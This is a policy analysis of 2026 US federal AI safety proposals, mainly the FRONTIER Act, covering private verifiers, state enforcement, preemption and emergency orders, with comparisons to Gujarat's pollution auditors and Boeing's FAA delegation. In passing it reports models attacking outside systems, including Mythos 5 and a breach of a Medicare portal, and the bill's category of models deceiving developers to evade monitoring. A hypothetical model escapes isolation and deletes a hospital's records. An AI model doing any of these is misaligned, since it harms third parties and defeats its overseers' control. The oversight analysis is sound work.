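Suppose a verifier estimates that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, counting lives as well as property. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 10 per cent, the expected harm is $100 billion and the model fails. The result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well, and a verifier that wanted to please its client could choose the lower figure without saying anything provably false.

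The definition also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous. At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a model worth $5 billion would fail, although the one worth $50 billion passed. That may be reasonable, but it is a judgement about how much risk the public should bear, and the bill leaves much of that judgement to private firms. ARI objects that the developer can also still decide to release a dangerous model after doing its own cost-benefit analysis. The IVO's opinion puts some pressure on the developer, but only an emergency order can stop the release.

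Supporters think the flexibility outweighs this drawback. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not putting detailed technical standards into law (*The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). Fathom, the organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, likes the competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke a licence. The flexibility is a strong point in the bill's favour, because models improve so fast that a test written into a statute would probably be useless within a year or two.

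The bill protects verifiers from lawsuits, whereas Ball would protect developers. If a model that a licensed IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But an IVO that was merely careless would not have to pay its victims, so the risk of losing its licence would have to be its main incentive to be careful.

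### Who would license the verifiers

According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an earlier proposal would have had CAISI's director license the IVOs. The FRONTIER Act gives that job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes how little the bill does to set up the office responsible. The bill does charge developers a registration fee, but only to cover the cost of the registration system.

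There may not be many firms to license. ARI points out that no independent private market for this work exists yet, and wants the government to do the assessments itself until one develops. Under the bill, the largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on work. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days allowed for writing the licensing rules, the requirement would start about 18 months after the bill became law, even if the first licence followed immediately.

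GAO would report to Congress every year on how many IVOs were licensed, whether they had enough capacity, what kept new ones from entering the market, and how independent they were of the AI industry. This information would be useful, but it wouldn't show whether the IVOs' assessments were correct.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Economists have tested what happens when companies choose and pay the people who check them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, in which 233 of 473 factories were randomly assigned to a new system and the other 240 stayed under the old one.

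Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, instead of letting the factory choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors hid most of the violations. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from using more honest people.

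Factories under the new system also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Honest reports gave the regulator a reason to act against them.

The FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors introduced it, has only part of this design.

| | Gujarat's new system | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The researchers, at random | The developer, from the licensed IVOs |
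| Who pays | A central fund, at a fixed rate | The developer, subject to federal conflict-of-interest rules |
| Who repeats the work | Technicians, for a random sample of readings | An IVO, if the Under Secretary orders it |
| What depends on accuracy | The auditor's pay, in the second year | The IVO's licence |

The bill forbids any payment that depends on the result of the yearly audit of whether a developer followed its framework. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this is not enough, because an auditor on a flat fee still wants the client to hire it again next year.

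Trahan has since revised the bill, and the summary released on 19 November 2026 includes changes concerning evaluators' access and government assignment of verifiers. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, but a verifier that still negotiated its fee with the developer would have some reason to please it. Paying verifiers from a central fund financed by developers would remove that incentive at little extra cost.

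The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone would achieve. AI assessments are also harder to check than pollution readings. A second technician can measure the same chimney and show that the first reading was wrong, but if two IVOs disagree about whether a risk is acceptable, it may be impossible to say which is wrong. The government could still repeat the parts of an assessment that have definite answers, such as whether a safeguard blocked a set of dangerous requests.

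Verifiers will also depend on what the developer's staff wrote down. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight starts too late without records made at the time. Without such records, a verifier that arrives six months after a release decision may see only a tidy explanation written later.

### When the company's own staff do the checking

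Aviation regulators have gone further than the FRONTIER Act would by letting a manufacturer's employees approve parts of its designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises employees of companies such as Boeing to do much of this work on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

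A House committee that investigated the crashes found serious conflicts of interest in the arrangement. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents who did this work for the FAA had perceived possible undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the system, partly by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf.

Flying became very safe during the decades when the FAA relied on such employees, but the crashes show how delegation can fail when a company changes a product after the regulator has formed its view. AI developers change their products much more often than Boeing does. To address this, the FRONTIER Act requires an IVO to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, but this works only if someone tells the IVO about the change.

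### The dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned how staff had communicated with an outside evaluator. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

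The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

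Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive information, and even a sincere safety researcher could mishandle it. But whichever account is true, other employees may become more cautious with evaluators because they cannot easily tell what would get them fired.

The FRONTIER Act would help somewhat by giving an IVO a legal right to speak to staff. It would not clearly protect an employee who volunteered something the IVO had not asked about. The earlier proposal DLA Piper described included a section against retaliation, but Trahan's July summary of the FRONTIER Act lists none. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. This protection probably would not cover a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR.

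### Private verifiers compared with states

Private verifiers could probably hire experts more easily than state agencies. They can pay more, and an engineer can work on several developers' models without moving between state governments. But many of the best candidates will have worked for the developers, hold shares in them or hope to work for them later. Careful conflict-of-interest rules can reduce this problem, though very strict ones might leave too few qualified people.

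One assessment by a verifier can also cover a model used in all 50 states, so no state needs its own testing team and developers do not have to satisfy 50 sets of inspectors. Hadfield and Clark expect that private regulators could work across national borders too, with a licence from each government. But if a few IVOs use the same flawed method, they could miss the same danger everywhere.

States are more accountable to the public. Voters can remove a governor or an attorney general, and a state can investigate an uncooperative company. An IVO does not answer to voters, and it would have to rely on the government to punish a developer that refused it access. Under the bill, the federal freedom of information law would not cover the assessment material the government receives, so the public would mostly see what the developer chose not to redact. California's incident reports are also secret,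 but Californians can vote against the officials who read them.

This matters most for the decision about acceptable risk. A verifier may well know more than a legislator about whether a safeguard works, but it has no special claim to decide what chance of mass deaths the public should accept in return for a useful model. Congress or a federal agency could set that limit, for example as a maximum probability for each kind of disaster, and ask verifiers to estimate whether a model is below it. The estimates would still be rough, but a developer could no longer justify a higher risk by predicting a larger profit.

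## How close do current bills come, and what would a full programme need?

None of the main federal proposals of 2026 would pay states to oversee AI developers in their own way and then audit the results. All of them would set the basic duties of frontier developers in federal law, but they differ on whether states could go further and whether state officials could help enforce the federal rules.

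### The proposals of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have applied the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws nationwide and displaced state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Trahan's office, names two California laws that the draft would have displaced, one fully and one in part. The first requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The second requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate.

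Trahan's office called the draft cooperative federalism and compared it to the federal law on children's online privacy and to the Clean Air Act. The privacy comparison is fair, because state attorneys general can sue websites that break the federal rules. The Clean Air Act comparison fits poorly, because that law lets states decide how to meet a federal limit, and the draft would have left them no such decision about frontier developers.

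A critic quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers before Congress passed anything like it.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members of the House introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would displace state law on fewer subjects than the June draft, but with no expiry date. The sponsors presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

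Opposition to that part of the bill grew over the summer. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for a strong federal floor that would let states add their own rules. They also wanted the government, not the companies, to set binding safety standards.

On 19 November two House proposals moved in that direction. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the bill text to follow (Targeted News Service). The revision would make the federal rules a floor, giving up much of the single national standard promised in the July bill. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,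 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

A Senate draft would instead impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Developers would choose the precautions, and someone else would decide later whether they were reasonable. That suits a technology that changes quickly, but a developer may not learn what the law required until after an accident.

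OpenAI has promoted what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt matching laws that can later become the national standard. California, New York and Illinois have already gone some way towards this. The approach also reverses New Federalism's division of roles, because the states would set the goal and would have to avoid experimenting with how to meet it.

| Proposal | Who sets goals | Who chooses means | Who audits | Who pays | Who can override |
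|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Federalism model | Congress | States | A federal agency | Mostly the federal government | The federal agency |
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Congress and the Commerce Department | Developers, under federal minimum rules | Private auditors, and verifiers licensed by CAISI | Developers hire the verifiers, and Congress funds CAISI | Congress displaces state rules on development for three years |
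| FRONTIER Act, July | Congress and the Commerce Department | Developers, under federal minimum rules | Private auditors, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Developers hire both | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model, and states cannot add rules on the subjects covered |
| FRONTIER Act, revised in November | Congress, as a floor | Developers, plus states that want more | Verifiers, with a government role in assigning them | Awaits the bill text | Awaits the bill text |
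| SAFE AI Act outline | Congress, as a floor | Developers, plus states that want more | An outside examiner | Awaits the bill text | Federal officials, in an emergency |
| Reverse federalism | States, then Congress | Developers, under matching state laws | Private auditors, where a state requires them | Developers | Congress, once it adopts a national law |

The bills differ most from New Federalism in the third column, because they mostly let developers, rather than states, choose the means. The November proposals would let states add requirements, but their sponsors have announced no federal audit of how well states do this and no penalty for a state that does it badly.

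None of this is close to becoming law. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was pressing for a September committee session to amend it. According to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, he wanted to add rules on keeping models contained during testing, after the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Beyer and his colleagues were still asking experts for advice on the SAFE AI Act's text in late November. In June the House science committee approved a narrower bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that it has not passed by then.

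### State attorneys general as enforcers

The July FRONTIER Act gives states one substantial job, enforcing the law against developers. A state attorney general who opts in would receive the incident reports that developers send to the Commerce Department, along with the verifiers' assessments. This access would fix a weakness of current state laws, which cannot oblige the federal government to share information. The attorney general could then sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day, or ask a court to order it to comply.

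The reports would also cover more than California's do. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not someone is hurt. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal might have counted, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and lawyers could argue about whether a model that strays into someone else's computer during a test is out of control.

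Under the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, federal lawsuits would take priority over state ones. If Illinois's attorney general sued a developer in March for hiding an incident, and the US attorney general sued over the same violation in May, Illinois's case would stop until the federal case ended. Illinois could then continue if a judge had dismissed the federal case without deciding who was right, but probably not if the federal government had settled for a token amount.

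One argument for a second enforcer is that it protects the public when companies have captured the first. Under the July bill, a state could act if federal officials did nothing, but a captured federal government could block a strong state case by filing a weak one.

### What states would lose

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the bill targets California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, set rules for their own agencies, and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI would probably survive under that last exception.

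The bill's wording leaves gaps. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so California could argue that its duties are not "new". A state law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models, as California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. The bill might therefore displace the light rules that states have adopted while allowing stricter ones that they have so far rejected. A court could still strike down a shutdown requirement for conflicting with the federal scheme, but the sponsors would do better to settle the question in the text.

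*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, raises a different worry, that state laws would give way to federal duties that might not survive a court challenge. The bill has no clause on what would happen to the rest of it if a court struck down one part. At worst, the ban on state rules could remain in force after the federal rules meant to replace them were gone. A sentence ending the ban if the federal duties lapse would solve the problem.

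### Two designs that give states more to do

Rubenstein suggests that Congress fund state programmes on AI. These programmes could be based on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides AI risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. In 2025 Rubenstein knew of no proposal to build this framework into a state programme.

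The FRONTIER Act also gives states no programme to run and no grants, though it would make developers draw on widely accepted national practices, which could include NIST's. The nearest thing to a block-grant programme is a state adopting NIST's framework on its own. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, gives companies that follow NIST's guidance on generative AI a defence against some penalties. But Texas did this without federal approval or money, and no federal official checks the results.

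Hung's design relies on legal permission more than money. It combines conditional preemption with waivers that let a state depart from the federal standards. A well-known waiver of this kind, in the Clean Air Act, lets California set stricter emission standards for new cars if the EPA agrees. Other states may copy California's standards but may not write their own, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules.

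A two-standard limit would suit AI, because a developer could comply with the stricter standard everywhere. But a waiver depends on which federal government is in office. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling three of California's waivers for cars and trucks. An AI company would hesitate to spend heavily on meeting a state rule that might disappear after the next election, and a state would hesitate to hire specialists to enforce it.

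### A full version

A complete New Federalism programme would take pieces from several of these designs and add others. The version here is hypothetical and assumes that Congress has given CAISI binding powers over developers.

Congress would first have to specify the result it wanted. It could set a maximum acceptable probability for each kind of disaster and have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such levels, modelled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Under that proposal, federal agencies would also set the safeguards for each level. In a New Federalism version, those agencies would set only the level of protection required, and states would decide how developers should reach it.

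A state that wanted the job would submit a plan to CAISI covering its powers, staff and methods. CAISI would judge the plan against a fixed written standard. Unlike OSHA's test for state plans, this standard would not drop whenever the federal agency weakened.

Each developer would answer to one lead state, normally where it has its headquarters. Otherwise two states with approved plans could give it conflicting orders about the same model. The European Union does this for data protection. Ireland leads on Meta and Google because their European headquarters are in Dublin, and other countries have often complained that it is slow or lenient. In 2023, when Ireland found that Meta had unlawfully sent Europeans' data to the United States, it did not propose a fine. A board of European regulators overruled it, and Meta had to pay €1.2 billion. An American version would need a way to overrule a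 lead state that favoured a local employer.

Developers would use a single form to report serious incidents to the lead state and CAISI at the same time, and any state attorney general could read the reports. CAISI would also test every new frontier model itself and have a legal right to the access it needed. Federal auditors could then compare a state's account of a developer with evidence the state had not produced.

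Funding the programme would be easier than the rest of it. Lead states could each get about $10 million a year for an office of 25 specialists, and perhaps a small separate payment for sending data in the right format. Three lead states would cost around $30 million a year, less than a third of the $100 million a year that the June draft would have authorised for CAISI. CAISI had $15 million at the time.

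A credible takeover power would cost more. CAISI would need enough inspectors to replace a lead state that failed, at least for one developer, and would have to keep them busy and up to date until then. Congress would pay for much of the same expertise twice. Having federal inspectors work alongside the state's on ordinary cases could reduce that duplication, but would make the state's contribution harder to see.

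Few states would take part. Because most leading developers are based in California, the programme would begin mostly as an agreement between that state and the federal government.

### One developer's year

A hypothetical developer called Tamarack, based in San Francisco, files its safety framework with California's office in January and sends a copy to CAISI. California's inspectors require Tamarack to keep each new model on an isolated network until it has passed the company's tests. Another lead state might have allowed internet access if an engineer watched every test. Either rule is lawful if it provides the protection that the federal standard requires.

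Tamarack finishes training a model in March. CAISI tests it for three weeks, finds that it can break into well-defended networks without help, and puts it in the second-highest hazard level. California checks the safeguards for that level, and Tamarack releases the model in April.

On 9 June an engineer accidentally connects an isolated test machine to the internet. A copy of the model doing a hacking exercise gets into the computers of a hospital group in Ohio and deletes some appointment records. Tamarack notices on 12 June and reports the incident on 14 June, within the 72-hour limit.

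The next day, California's inspectors examine the company's logs. CAISI runs the same exercise 50 times on the version that customers use, and the model attacks outsiders in four of them. On 19 June California orders Tamarack to switch off the model's unsupervised internet access for every customer. The order affects users in all 50 states, which would normally invite a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause. But Congress can authorise states to burden interstate trade, and a well-drafted law would give that authorisation for approved plans. Ohio's attorney general has read the report and sues Tamarack under Ohio's ordinary law on computer damage.

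California might not act so firmly. Tamarack could insist that one careless engineer was to blame and remind the governor how many people it employs. The law could transfer the incident to CAISI if California made no decision within five working days, leaving the rest of the state's programme alone. The transfer would have to be automatic, because CAISI might otherwise hesitate, as the EPA did in Flint.

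Tamarack replaces the model in September. The following March, CAISI publishes its evaluation of California's performance over the year. California responded quickly to the June report, but its inspectors had found only four of the ten near misses that federal auditors found in a sample of Tamarack's logs. The state agrees to search the logs every month.

That finding is useful and may make another accident at Tamarack less likely, but it comes nine months after the hospital incident and six months after the company withdrew the model.

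### Audits and the speed of AI

Nine months would be quick compared with the older programmes. The EPA adopted its current ozone limit in October 2015 and in 2018 finished naming most of the areas that failed it. Areas in the second-mildest category had until August 2024 to comply, nearly nine years after the agency set the limit. A new workplace safety plan can take four years or more to get OSHA's final approval.

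AI developers work much faster. In July 2026, AISI, the British testing institute, caught Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacking outsiders. By October, AISI was comparing that model with its successor, Mythos 5.1, and three other Anthropic models. The table shows how much METR's time horizon (the length of software task that a model completes half the time) would grow during various oversight steps if it kept doubling every 3.6 months.

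| Step | Time | Growth in the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Up to 45 days | 1.3 times |
| Longest gap between a verifier's reports under the FRONTIER Act | 6 months | 3 times |
| Federal evaluation of a state programme | 12 months | 10 times |
| Final approval of a workplace safety plan, at the slowest set-up | 4 years | 10,000 times |

The last figure assumes the trend continues for four years, and it could easily slow before then. But even going by the yearly figure, an evaluator would usually be judging how a state had handled models much weaker than the ones in use.

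A slow cycle harms some parts of the programme less than others. A federal limit on the chance of mass deaths should not need changing every few months, and a yearly review can show whether a state office has enough staff or lets companies ignore its letters. Specific tests and safeguards go out of date much sooner, so the lead state would need to be able to change them within days, without waiting for CAISI to approve a new plan.

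Delay also increases the risk of an accident. Suppose a developer adopts a faulty safeguard that creates a 0.5 per cent chance of an irreversible accident each month. If the fault begins at a random point in the evaluation year, the year ends six months later on average. If auditors need another four months to report, the fault lasts ten months, and the chance of an accident in that time is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9 per cent. If an inspector finds the fault within a month, the chance is 0.5 per cent.

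After an irreversible accident, an audit can establish what went wrong and who should pay, and it might deter other developers. But it can't retrieve a dangerous model that has been stolen or published, because anyone who has the file can copy it. By contrast, a state that fails to control ozone one summer can clean the air by the next. New Federalism depends on states being able to correct their failures in this way, because the federal government doesn't intervene until it has seen the results.

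For the worst risks, someone has to check before the harm is possible. The FRONTIER Act goes only part of the way. A developer would have to publish a report on a new model before or at release, but would not have to wait for anyone to read the report, and the release could fall between two of the verifier's reports. Even a check at release may be too late, since companies use new models internally first. The bill would require large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

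### Emergency powers

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders when a danger cannot wait for an audit, including orders covering models that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, without warning if the danger was too urgent to give notice. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. A final order would require a full written finding.

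An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless it said otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company that had done nothing wrong could therefore lose more than a month of business before a judge looked at the evidence. That seems acceptable if the danger is real, but the official who issued the order would also make the decision after the hearing.

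The threshold is also high, because the Secretary must find a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage as in California's law. Tamarack's break-in at the hospital group might not have qualified. For incidents of that size, the July bill offers lawsuits and a verifier's recommendations, both slower than California's order in the example. Either a lead state or a federal agency with ordinary powers to restrict a model would fill that gap.

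In June 2026 the federal government intervened without such a law, using export controls to keep non-citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. A week after what it called the "Fable incident", LawAI argued that the government did need to address the national security risks of the most advanced models, but in a transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate way. Export controls are a poor substitute for safety rules. They can limit who has access to a model, but a dangerous model can do just as much harm if an American uses it, or through its own actions inside the company that built it.

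The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to block any other action that rested substantially on that ground, which would give developers some protection from improvised orders. But a president could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as keeping American technology away from foreign rivals, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess claims about national security.

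A separate House bill, introduced in July after an OpenAI model's hack, would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The SAFE AI Act outline includes targeted emergency authority too.

The FRONTIER Act gives states no emergency power. A verifier must refer an imminent danger to the Commerce Secretary, but may choose whether to refer violations to state attorneys general. If the Secretary did nothing, a state that wanted to stop the model would need a court order under its general laws, which could take longer than the developer needs to release its next model.
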